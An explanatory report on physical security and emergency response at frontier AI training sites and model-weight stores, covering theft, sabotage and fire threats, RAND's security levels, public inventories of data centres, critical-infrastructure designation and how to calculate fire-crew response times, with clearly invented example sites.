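# Physical security and emergency response at frontier AI training sites and model-weight stores: how gaps are found and missed

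## The sites, the threats and the three kinds of capacity

A frontier AI training site is a data centre, or a group of linked buildings, whose chips train the most capable AI models. The clusters inside run to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Few buildings can do this work, and many were built where land and electricity were available, often far from a large fire station. Their physical security and emergency response depend on people inside and outside the AI industry, including fire crews, police, inspectors, guards and in some cases soldiers. The practical problem is to find out whether these people's capacity matches the importance of the building they protect.

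Training a model produces a file of numbers called its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters with which a model processes inputs and generates outputs. Anyone with a copy can run the model if they have suitable chips and know its architecture (the structure the model had before training began). *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), supplies much of the field's vocabulary. According to RAND, a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND also estimated that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage.

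A weight store is any place that holds a full copy of a model's weights. RAND lists five environments where weights need protection: the training cluster; the research environment, where staff adjust and study the trained model; internal deployment, for the company's own use; the public service that answers customers' requests; and on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model itself. A machine needs the weights to run a model, so each of these environments may hold a copy. The public service also has to stay online almost constantly. Some copies sit in colocation buildings, where several companies rent space for their machines. In *Security*, a conference talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice she expected developers to scale back.

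Keeping extra copies of a model's weights makes theft easier and total loss less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that each store has a 2 per cent chance a year of a successful theft and a 2 per cent chance of a destructive fire. For a developer with ten independent stores, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, while the chance that fire destroys all ten is negligible. This calculation assumes independence, which fails inside a data-centre region, where many data centres share power, water, network links and emergency services. Two fires there on the same night would need the same fire engines. Spare copies also protect only the weights and can't replace chips destroyed in a fire.

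### Theft, attack and accident

Theft of weights leaves the original in place, so it need not interrupt any service or set off an alarm, and the owner may learn of it late or never. IAPS notes that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have remained undetected in critical American networks for months or even years. Weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites training costs of a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, while running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Bengio and colleagues point out that thieves could also strip out the safeguards, and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a developer. The size of the weights helps the defender, because nobody can memorise terabytes, and moving them out of a building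 unnoticed is harder than carrying off an idea. Protection against theft depends on guards, security engineers and counter-intelligence officers rather than the fire service.

People also use the word theft for distillation, which is a different problem. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described it as prompting one model and training another on its outputs. She cited a report by the AI company Anthropic that three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million such interactions. The weights never left the data centre, so guards could not have stopped this. RAND counts distillation as a way of stealing a model because its study covers "mimicry" of weights as well as copying, but an audit of buildings and their surroundings can leave distillation out.

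Sabotage and attacks target the site or the model's integrity. They range from tampering with a component before delivery to an armed assault or an air strike, and data centres came under attack in 2026. IAPS expects states such as Russia and China to consider sabotage where AI systems support military or industrial projects. Thiergart argues that this threat could grow even as theft becomes less useful. A rival that already has an equally good model gains little by stealing a competitor's, but it may gain a great deal by setting that competitor back a few months, especially when AI systems are speeding up AI research. Her argument is a forecast about incentives and rests on no recorded case. It still matters for ranking sites, because a training cluster could be worth attacking when its weights are no longer worth stealing. Guards, police or military forces must respond first to an armed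 attack, and fire and medical crews follow once they can enter safely. Tampering first calls for someone qualified to inspect the inside of the equipment.

Fire is the main accidental threat. A faulty battery or cable can do as much damage as a saboteur, without any of the warning signs that a security team watches for. Inspectors can make a fire less likely, but once one starts, the outcome depends on how soon enough trained firefighters arrive with enough water. In the first minutes nobody may know whether a fire is an accident or an attack, so firefighters and security responders can both end up at the same gate.

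### RAND's attackers and security levels

The common vocabulary for the first harm comes from RAND. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (OC for "operational capacity"). They then compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of advancing towards a model's weights, in nine categories. Seven of the vectors involve unauthorised physical access, with armed break-in and military takeover at the extreme end. Another five target people, for example through bribery or extortion. The researchers asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with only basic security.

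RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker. A system at a given level should probably thwart attackers of the class with the same number, although for SL5 RAND says only that one "could plausibly" claim this. Each level has a benchmark, a list of measures that includes everything from the levels below. Most of the measures concern software and staff. The table shows RAND's measures for the building.

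| Level | Attackers it should thwart | Main physical measures at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and untargeted mass attempts | The ordinary security of a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Guards; entry for authorised people only; a log of visitors |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, insiders | Guards or locks at all times; sweeps for intruders and for unauthorised devices; staged attempts to get into the building |
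| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | More guards and electronic surveillance; meticulous logs of all access; no personal or other devices near the weights |
| SL5 | OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states | Heavier guarding again; supervision of everyone who enters; rigorous, routine device inspections |

RAND offers these as benchmarks for calibration, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. It also warns that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so good software security will not protect a company whose premises are open to anyone. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet attainable and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

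Two features of the framework limit its use for physical audits. First, the experts agreed fairly closely about digital attacks, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, and they disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about less capable attackers. The scores are therefore least reliable where a site planner would most want to use them. Second, RAND considered the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and set aside the integrity and availability of the model, which sabotage and fire threaten. A building could meet every physical measure at SL4 with no fire crew within an hour's drive, and the lack of one would not lower its security level.

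The two aims can conflict. Supervising everyone who enters helps protect against spies, but it is hard to do when twenty firefighters arrive at night. The usual way to settle such conflicts in advance is a pre-incident plan, in which the operator and responders agree on access, hazards and command.

### How well the weights are protected now

Bengio and colleagues judge that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protection against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to RAND's SL3, while others have made no public commitment on security. The paper cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable and best-resourced attackers. Bengio and colleagues expect that some improvements could come quickly with coordinated effort, but that others, such as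 secure facilities and hardware supply chains, will take years. Companies also lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold.

In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, placed most frontier developers at the end of SL2 and on the way to a solid SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well below. She presented this as her own estimate, since no company publishes its level, and it is now well over a year old. Nothing suggests that the top of the scale has become easy to reach since then. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still counts protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

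Bengio and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, no case of weight theft had been confirmed and publicly documented. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because most AI companies have no duty to report incidents. IAPS notes that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 after judging that the attacker acted alone. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND also counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and Mistral.

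A possible later case is Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers and was breached twice in October 2026. Greig's (2026) *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, which draws on the company's notice, reports that in the second breach intruders came in through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and gained access to datasets and "other AI-related data". Inc. Russia, a business news site, includes model weights in its list of what Fireworks said was compromised. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg, mentions partially created AI models but connects them with the first breach. These accounts do not fully agree. Fireworks gives developers access to open models, whose original weights anyone can download, so any weights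 the intruders reached were more likely a customer's adapted version than a frontier developer's secret. The December statement therefore still seems to hold for the leading closed models, but it would now be rash to claim that nobody has ever stolen weights of any kind. The second breach is also relevant to listing weight stores, because the intruders came in through machines that another company owned.

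### Response, inspection and protection

Three kinds of capacity protect a site from these harms. Response capacity is the trained people and equipment that can reach a site and act during an incident, such as a fire crew that arrives in ten minutes with breathing apparatus and a supply of foam. Mutual aid agreements, under which neighbouring services send crews to one another, add to this capacity, though the extra crews usually take longer to arrive.

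Inspection capacity means qualified people with the legal right and the time to examine a site before anything goes wrong. An example is a county fire inspector who understands large battery rooms, has time to visit and is legally allowed to enter. Protective capacity covers whatever can prevent or stop an attack, such as an armed guard force at the perimeter or a military unit that can shoot down a drone. It depends on legal authority as much as equipment, because a guard who can see a drone but has no legal power to bring it down can only give warning.

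A coverage gap exists where a site is important enough to need one of these capacities, but the capacity is absent, too far away, too small or not authorised to act. The size of the gap is the capacity that the site's rank requires minus the capacity that can arrive in time and lawfully act, with a minimum of zero. A remote site does not necessarily have a gap, since a warehouse of old billing records, for example, may not need a fire engine less than an hour away.

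### An audit in four steps

The definition suggests a procedure in which an auditor lists the sites, ranks them by how much harm their loss, sabotage or theft would cause, measures the capacity available to each, and compares that capacity with the ranking. Ranking the sites is a subject in itself, and the order can change depending on which harm is considered.

This example uses three invented sites. Alder, in a rural county, trains a model. Birch is a colocation building in a city, where one tenant's machines run that model for customers. Cedar, next door to Alder, stores old business records. Under the auditor's rule, also invented, Alder and Birch have the highest rank, so each needs 20 firefighters within 15 minutes, a specialist inspection every year and guards with access to every room. Cedar needs six firefighters within 30 minutes. Six volunteers can reach Alder in 12 minutes, and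 another 18 firefighters can come from the next county in 35. Only the six volunteers count, so Alder is 14 firefighters short, even though 24 would appear on paper. Cedar has the same crews and no gap. Birch has 40 firefighters within eight minutes, but it has a gap in protection because the landlord's guards may not enter the tenant's locked area.

Errors in each step carry over to the next. If the auditor had listed only buildings that train models, the list would have left out Birch, and no later measurement could have revealed that a full copy of the weights sat behind a door the guards could not open. A ranking by electricity use might also put Birch near the bottom, because no models are trained there. Measured response times are of little use if the list of sites is wrong, even though they look like the hard evidence in such an exercise.

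Nobody appears to have published an audit that matches a ranked list of real AI sites to the response, inspection and protective capacity near each one, although the pieces exist separately. One reason may be that an audit with names and distances would give attackers a list of targets, so a government or insurer that had made one would have good reason to keep it private. According to IAPS, there is also no security standard specific to AI data centres, so an auditor has no agreed figure for what a site of a given rank requires.

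The methods therefore come from older fields. Fire services calculate which addresses a crew can reach in a given time. Power-grid operators rank installations by the damage their loss would cause, nuclear sites stage mock attacks on their own guards, and the authorities responsible for classified facilities inspect and approve buildings before they hold secrets. RAND already borrows from the last group in its SL5 benchmark, which calls for protection equivalent to that given to Top Secret compartmented information. Thiergart doubts that such practices will transfer unchanged. She thinks American security clearances take too long for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens, and that strict compartments between teams would slow research more than the companies could tolerate. She also thinks it would be extremely hard to get the engineers to move to the desert and work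 beside the machines.

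## Inventories and rankings of important sites

No government appears to publish a list of the sites where companies train frontier models. Researchers compile the best public lists from satellite images, planning documents and company announcements. They rank the sites by size because outsiders can measure it. Governments rank infrastructure by the harm its loss would cause, which is closer to what an audit needs, but they usually keep the results confidential and wrote most of the criteria for older kinds of infrastructure.

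### How researchers find and measure a data centre

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, maintains a public inventory of large AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its staff first learn of a site from news reports, company announcements, social media or other databases, or notice it while studying a nearby site. They then look for it in satellite images. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands beside the building or on its roof. This equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. A series of images also shows when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs.

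Documents supply some of the information missing from the images. Backup generators burn diesel, so operators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. Grid operators sometimes announce large new customers, and companies sometimes disclose how much power a site has or how many chips it holds. Each of these sources has weaknesses. Permits, for example, record plans that may change, and some local governments don't put them online. Total generator capacity is often a fair guide to a site's peak demand, but operators of the largest AI sites increasingly install backup for much less than peak demand.

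Epoch's main calculation starts from the cooling equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing hardware can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. A hypothetical building with 60 cooling units of 2 MW each and an overhead of 1.2 would have 100 MW of IT power. To estimate the whole building's demand, Epoch multiplies IT power by another ratio, by default 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. At 1.4, the hypothetical building would need 140 MW. When Epoch knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip and adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment. Epoch trusts this chip-based method more but can seldom use it.

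Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the cooling method could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another figure to compare with, the model's results fell between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Epoch had tuned the model on the same reference data, however, which makes this weaker evidence of accuracy. Misidentifying equipment can also cause errors. At a site in Wisconsin, Epoch's staff at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Overall, Epoch expects an estimate to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

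### What the power ranking can support

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first, at about 946 MW. By 6 November, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) listed Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle ahead of it, at about 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene third, at about 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The ranking is based on the power a site can draw today. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity, at about 2,263 MW in 2028.

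The error range is much wider than the differences in estimated power between these sites. A factor of 1.4 either way puts New Carlisle between 741 and 1,452 MW and Colossus 2 between 676 and 1,324 MW. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is only about a 60 per cent chance that New Carlisle is larger. An auditor can use the list to tell a very large site from a medium-sized one but shouldn't rely on it to identify the largest.

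Epoch estimates that its database covers 45 per cent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 78 per cent. Most of the sites are in the United States, where the threshold for inclusion is roughly 100 MW at full size. Epoch applies a lower threshold abroad, mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and adds planned sites only once construction has started. A site's absence is therefore weak evidence that it is unimportant, and an inventory built on these rules will miss small buildings that hold copies of weights.

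Epoch AI counts data centres in a way that may not suit emergency planning. It defines an AI data centre as one or more nearby buildings that share a hardware owner or an operator, and its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 km. Two groups of buildings 9 km apart could therefore appear as a single entry even if different fire stations would respond to each. An auditor would have to split such an entry into separate addresses before measuring response times.

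The owner of a site isn't always the company whose model is inside. AI companies rent computing power from other firms, often on secret terms, and Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who uses a site or how much of it they use. In a table of record-holding sites, Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, a competitor. The same table ranks sites by computing power, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If an auditor updates a list of sites only once a year, others will have long passed its largest site before the next update.

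### An inventory of AI supercomputers

An earlier inventory, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), lists systems that could train large AI models, found through company announcements, existing rankings and web searches. Each system had to be on one contiguous campus and have at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system of its time. The inventory includes 501 systems from the start of 2019 to February 2025, plus 225 older ones. Its main measure of performance is the theoretical maximum number of 16-bit calculations per second, summed over all of a system's chips.

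By this measure the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year (90 per cent confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), while their power needs doubled roughly every year. In March 2025 the largest system, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW. Doubling every year from there would give about 950 MW by November 2026. That is close to Epoch's figure for the largest site now, so the trend seems to have held, although the two inventories don't define power in exactly the same way.

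Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data capture only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The narrow interval around the growth rate does not show how many sites the list missed. They did better with the systems that matter most to an audit of training sites, finding about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs. They believe the sample broadly represents how capacity is divided between countries and sectors, but this is hard to check from the sample itself because its contents depend on how much each company chooses to publish. Google, for example, says little about where it uses its own chips.

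### The American list of critical assets

Under a 2007 law, the US Department of Homeland Security keeps a list of assets and systems whose destruction or disruption would have catastrophic national or regional effects. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) compiles the list through the National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program. States nominate assets, and CISA assigns those that qualify to one of two levels. The federal government also uses the list when awarding preparedness grants to states.

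The programme uses four measures of harm: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and damage to national security. An asset is on Level 1 only if its loss would pass the threshold on at least two of them. The thresholds are confidential, but the department compares the effects of such a loss to those of Hurricane Katrina or the attacks of 11 September 2001. The great majority of listed assets are on Level 2.

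A remote training site would fit these criteria badly. Its destruction would probably kill few people outside the building and force no long evacuation, so it could reach Level 1 only by meeting both of the remaining thresholds, for economic loss and national security. Theft of weights would not count, because it neither destroys nor disrupts the site.

*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a review by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that nine of the 12 CISA officials GAO interviewed and all ten infrastructure stakeholders questioned the programme's relevance and usefulness. One complaint was that the criteria didn't reflect cyberattacks or extreme weather. Another concerned harm spread over many places, where no single asset passes the threshold but the total matters nationally. At most 14 of the 56 states and territories sent new nominations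 or updates in any year from 2017 to 2021, so an asset could be missing because nobody had nominated it.

Water officials told GAO that when they prepared for a major hurricane in 2017, the ranked list included important assets such as a large hospital but left out the water system that kept the hospital open. If the storm had cut off the water, the hospital would have had to evacuate. The officials said the water sector generally disregarded the list.

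CISA had already begun work on a replacement. In 2019 it published 55 National Critical Functions, such as "supply water" and "provide medical care", and began tracing each one to the systems and physical assets behind it. This should catch the missing water system, because the analysis starts from the service people need. But most of the stakeholders GAO interviewed were not involved with the framework, didn't know about it or were unclear about its goals, and some couldn't tell where their organisations fell within it. GAO recommended that CISA involve them, seek input from the missing states and align its priorities with current threats.

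The programme ranks sites on the old list by consequences alone, following a change that GAO described in a 2013 report. Risk analysts usually combine the consequences of an attack or accident with the threat and the site's vulnerability. Ranking by consequences alone is worth keeping for audits of AI sites because a coverage audit measures protection separately. If vulnerability also counted towards rank, a well-guarded site would move down the list and its required protection would fall. The auditor might then conclude that the site had more guards than it needed.

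### Substations, and designation in Britain and the EU

American power companies follow a more exact procedure under CIP-014, a physical security standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid. Federal regulators ordered the standard after gunmen damaged transformers at a California substation in 2013. The first step is a coarse filter, and any transmission substation at 500 kV or above moves on to the next step. A substation between 200 and 499 kV moves on if it connects to at least three others and its lines score more than 3,000 points in total. Each line below 300 kV counts for 700 points and each line above 300 kV for 1,300, so a substation with two 345 kV lines and two 230 kV lines scores 4,000.

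The owner then simulates the grid without that substation. The substation counts as critical if its loss could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures across the wider network. An unaffiliated reviewer checks the result. The owner must then assess the threats to the site and write a security plan, which another outside party reviews. Owners repeat the assessment every 30 months if the last one found a critical substation and every 60 months if it did not.

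CIP-014's strength is that a second engineer can rerun its simulation and check the result. Nobody has a comparable model of the effects of losing a frontier training site. The simulation is also narrow, because it tests for failures that spread through the grid. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers for up to several days, but the failure did not spread. A substation that supplies an entire cluster of data centres could likewise fall outside the critical group if the rest of the grid would survive without it.

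Britain took a broader approach in September 2024, when the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. It promised a dedicated team of officials to monitor threats, priority access to the security agencies and help in coordinating the emergency services during an incident. The designation covers the whole sector without publicly ranking individual sites, and it doesn't provide rural fire services with more engines.

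The EU's 2022 Critical Entities Resilience Directive gave member states until July 2026 to identify critical organisations, rather than individual sites, in 11 sectors. These include digital infrastructure, so a data-centre company can appear on a national list. Member states judge how disruptive an incident would be by criteria such as the number of users, the dependence of other sectors, the likely duration, the area affected and the availability of alternatives. The last criterion helps in assessing AI sites because it separates services that can move to another building from those that can't. However, the directive exempts digital infrastructure from its main resilience duties and leaves those to NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, which also covers the physical environment of computer systems.

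### Where American data centres stand

Data centres are still not a critical infrastructure sector of their own in the United States. National Security Memorandum 22, issued in April 2024, recognises 16 sectors and gives each a lead federal agency. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*, there were still 16 in September 2026, with inconsistent definitions and overlapping boundaries. Companies need to know which sector, if any, they fall in, because CISA is preparing rules that will require covered organisations to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA estimates that these rules will cover more than 300,000 organisations, so being in a sector is little evidence of an organisation's importance.

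In June 2026, American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) called for AI data centres to become the 17th critical infrastructure sector, under CISA, with federal minimum standards for physical and cyber security. It also called for more money and staff for CISA, and a body to coordinate the agencies that deal with power, water and data. The Washington think tank argues that no federal agency is now responsible for analysing new risks to data centres or for leading the national response when someone attacks one. This slightly overstates the problem. As the think tank explains elsewhere in the paper, data centres already fall under several sectors with different lead agencies, and CISA is the lead agency for information technology, so the problem is more divided responsibility than a complete lack of it. A 17th sector would give operators one office to deal with, but someone would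 still have to rank the sites within it.

Two other federal documents from 2026 mention data centres and are easy to confuse with sector designation. In March, the White House's national cyber strategy named data centres among the infrastructure that the country should "identify, prioritize, and harden", according to Mondaq's *White House’s New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries* (2026). In August, the White House dropped data centres and advanced cloud services from its list of critical and emerging technologies, according to the Russian technology site CNews, which cited an article in Tom's Hardware. Agencies use that list to direct technology policy, including export controls, foreign investment screening and research funding, so the removal did not lower the protection of any building.

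CISA changed its priorities on 26 October 2026 with a new strategy, CISA 2030. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*, the strategy gives lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrates resources on infrastructure whose disruption would have the gravest consequences. The agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, had explained the reasoning in September, when he told a conference that the government cannot protect every system equally, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*. CISA had by then lost about a third of its workforce.

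CISA's shift away from an all-hazards approach could help or hurt AI sites. Ranking sites by consequences might favour a handful of very valuable buildings over thousands of ordinary ones. But an all-hazards approach gives a battery fire the same standing as sabotage, so less of it could mean less attention to accidents. The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), citing the news site Nextgov, reports that the strategy doesn't identify which services will lose resources. CISA must begin a review of its services within 60 days, present a plan for carrying out the strategy within 180 days, by late April 2027, and report on progress within a year (ExecutiveGov, 2026).

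CISA will also help the White House develop a National Risk Register that identifies and quantifies risks to infrastructure. Little else about the register is public, and nothing published shows that AI training sites will have an entry. Britain's register of the same name scores types of events, such as a power failure or a terrorist attack, by likelihood and impact. If the American register follows that model, an auditor could learn from it how seriously the government takes an attack on a data centre, but not which data centre matters most.

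### From whole organisations to particular capabilities

A list of organisations can be too coarse even when every name is right. In May 2026 CISA and the US Army began moving away from such lists for defence critical infrastructure, the civilian and military systems on which the armed forces depend. Jamison (2026) reports in *CISA, Army Partner to Strengthen Defense Critical Infrastructure Cyber Resilience* that the two organisations will identify the specific capabilities the military needs and set measurable targets for keeping each one running and restoring it after a cyber incident. The change applies only to defence infrastructure, and CISA has not announced the same approach for commercial AI sites.

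Listing capabilities instead of organisations would suit frontier AI sites well. The colocation building in the first section had one tenant whose machines ran a frontier model. A list of organisations might include the landlord, which would give every room in the building the same rank, or the AI company, which would give its canteen the same rank as its weight stores. A list of capabilities would have an entry such as "keep this model's weights secret", which someone would trace to the locked room, the staff with access and any other building with a copy. They would have to repeat the tracing whenever the company moved a model. CISA's experience with the 55 functions suggests that this is slow work, and that the people who run the buildings may not know it is happening.

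### Regions and countries

Sites that share supplies can matter more as a group than any of them does alone. If six data centres of 100 MW each depend on the same substation and water company, an inventory with a 200 MW threshold would exclude all of them, even though a single failure could take 600 MW offline. Officials described this problem of scattered harm to GAO. To rank regions sensibly, an auditor has to group sites by the supplies they share, and the areas served by those supplies seldom follow county boundaries.

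Water is one such supply, and large data centres use up to 5 million gallons a day, according to the think tank American Security Project. Most of the water systems behind the major clusters belong to municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with very few IT staff, and there is little research on how secure they are. CISA has separate protocols for water and for information technology, but no federal body covers where the two overlap. Weather can also affect a whole region at once. The think tank cites the analytics firm First Street, which found that 79 per cent of the 97 data-centre markets it tracks face acute risks such as flooding, wildfire or extreme wind.

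A power failure can stop a data centre, and a large data centre that suddenly disconnects can disturb the grid. In September 2025 NERC documented weaknesses in how grid operators model these new loads, and within months data centres began to disconnect unexpectedly from the Eastern and Texas grids. A region's rank should therefore also reflect how much its data centres could disrupt the electricity supply of other users.

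AI supercomputer performance is heavily concentrated in the United States, which has about 75 per cent of the total in Pilz and colleagues' data, compared with China's 15 per cent. These shares would change if the data were less complete for some countries than for others. For example, if the data covered 20 per cent of American capacity, 10 per cent of Chinese capacity and 15 per cent of everyone else's, the true shares would be about 63 per cent for the United States and 25 per cent for China. The United States would still lead, but China's share would be two thirds larger. A system's location is also an imperfect guide to who controls it, because many of these systems serve remote customers through the cloud.

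American companies are also building AI data centres abroad, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) proposes to work out which assets and workloads can be located in which jurisdictions, and on what conditions. It describes four kinds of risk. Concentrating valuable assets in one facility attracts spies and saboteurs. A host government may have legal powers to demand data or alter operations. It may also gain leverage, because moving a data centre is slow and expensive. Finally, the site may be within range of a regional war, a danger that no agreement with the host can remove. The Brookings project, which Google.org funds, has not yet ranked any countries, but it plans to publish a framework for comparing these risks within nine months of August 2026.

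Brookings observes that machines answering users' questions work better close to those users, while training can take place almost anywhere. A simple rule would be to train models at home and serve foreign customers from sites abroad. This would keep the most expensive clusters out of reach of foreign wars, but it would do much less to prevent theft, because the machines abroad would hold copies of the weights. The rule would also have to distinguish between models, perhaps by keeping the newest ones at home. An overseas site would also rely on the host country's fire crews, police and inspectors, whom an American auditor may have no right to assess.

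### Three invented sites, three orders

Damson, Elder and Fir are invented sites. Damson is a 900 MW training site whose developer is improving a model already on sale and keeps copies of the weights elsewhere. Ten hospitals also use software that runs there, but they can switch to another site within an hour. Elder is a 300 MW site that runs software for 40 hospitals with no fallback, and repairs after a serious fire would take 72 hours. Elder holds only open models, which anybody can download. Fir is a 150 MW site with no outside customers, where a developer keeps an unreleased model.

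The auditor uses three measures: power, service loss, and harm from theft. Service loss is measured in hospital-hours, the number of hospitals multiplied by the hours each would be without the software. Harm from theft is measured in the months of lead over competitors that the developer would lose.

| Site | Power | Service loss | Harm from theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damson | 900 MW (1st) | 10 hospital-hours (2nd) | 3 months (2nd) |
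| Elder | 300 MW (2nd) | 2,880 hospital-hours (1st) | 0 months (3rd) |
| Fir | 150 MW (3rd) | 0 hospital-hours (3rd) | 12 months (1st) |

Each site ranks first on one measure. Damson's spare copies help with loss of service but not with theft. Power is a reasonable measure of the money at risk in a fire. Epoch assumes a capital cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which would make Damson worth about $34 billion, Elder $11 billion and Fir $6 billion. But ranking by power puts Fir last, even though a thief would do the most damage there.

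If an auditor combines the three columns into one score, the choice of weights in effect decides which site ranks first. Setting the highest value in each column to 100 and taking a plain average gives Elder 44 points, Damson 42 and Fir 39. If power counts for 40 per cent and the other two measures for 30 per cent each, Damson moves into first place with 48. If theft counts for 40 per cent instead, Fir leads with 45.

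It is safer to keep the rankings separate and compare each with the security or emergency capacity relevant to it. Elder ranks first for service loss, so a slow fire crew would hurt the public most there, and it is the first place to check response times. Fir ranks first for theft, so it is the place to examine guards and access rules. A fire could cost Damson's owner far more than Elder's, but whether the public should pay for extra fire engines for that reason is a political question that a ranking can't settle.

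## Calculating whether fire and police services can reach a site in time

Auditors usually check response times with a map. They plot the sites and the stations, calculate the driving time between them, choose a time limit and mark every site that no station can reach within it. Many commercial mapping packages can run this kind of analysis, according to UCGIS's *Location and Service Area Problems*, a reference article on geographic information systems.

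The auditor should calculate drive times along roads, because a crew 3 km away across a river may have to drive 15 km over the nearest bridge. The destination should be the gate that fire engines use, which on a large campus can be far from the postal address. The auditor also needs to know when each station is staffed. A map shows where a volunteer station's engines are parked, but the crew may be at work in the next town.

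A fixed limit makes coverage look more certain than it is. Erkut, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2007), in *Computational Comparison of Five Maximal Covering Models for Locating Ambulances*, give the example of a station with an eight-minute limit and average response times of 7.5 minutes to one address and 8.5 minutes to another, both with a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes. A simple map would show only the first address as covered. If response times follow a bell curve, a free ambulance would reach the first address in time on 58 per cent of calls and the second on 42 per cent. An auditor with dispatch records can estimate these percentages. Without those records, it helps to list how far each site's expected response time is above or below the limit.

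### Where the minutes go

The drive is only part of the response time. The National Fire Protection Association's *Standard for the Organization and Deployment of Fire Suppression Operations* (2020), known as NFPA 1710, is the American standard for fire departments with mainly full-time crews. It measures total response time from when the emergency call centre receives the alarm until the first crew starts to deal with the incident. The table compares its targets with the times at Hazel, an invented training site a four-minute drive from a fire station.

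| Stage | NFPA 1710 target, 2020 edition | Hazel |
|---|---|---|
| Call handling | Answer within 15 seconds, transfer to the dispatcher within 30, process within 64 | 1 min 49 s |
| Turnout (from alerting the crew to driving off) | 80 seconds | 1 min 20 s |
| Travel to the gate | 240 seconds for the first engine | 4 min |
| Entry to the site | None | 3 min |
| Reaching the fire inside the campus | None | 6 min 30 s |
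| Total | | 16 min 39 s |

Hazel would pass a map audit with a four-minute limit, although the drive is only about a quarter of the total response time and more than half comes after the engine reaches the gate. NFPA treats the last two stages as one interval, from arrival to first action. It sets no benchmark for it but requires departments to record it. These records can be hard to compare, because one crew may log its arrival at the gate and another at the building door.

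Hazel's times inside the gate are invented, but crews face the same causes of delay at real sites. IAFF's *Data centers are booming — and fire fighters must adapt to new challenges* (2025), an article from the North American firefighters' union, describes tight perimeter security and escorts for fire crews. New campuses in Red Oak, Texas, will cover as much as 300 acres. A square site that size is about 1.1 km across, so an engine moving at 25 km/h would take more than two and a half minutes to cross it. The crew must then walk through a very large building. A firefighter from Loudoun County, Virginia, advises crews to carry in every tool they might need, because going back to the engine takes so long.

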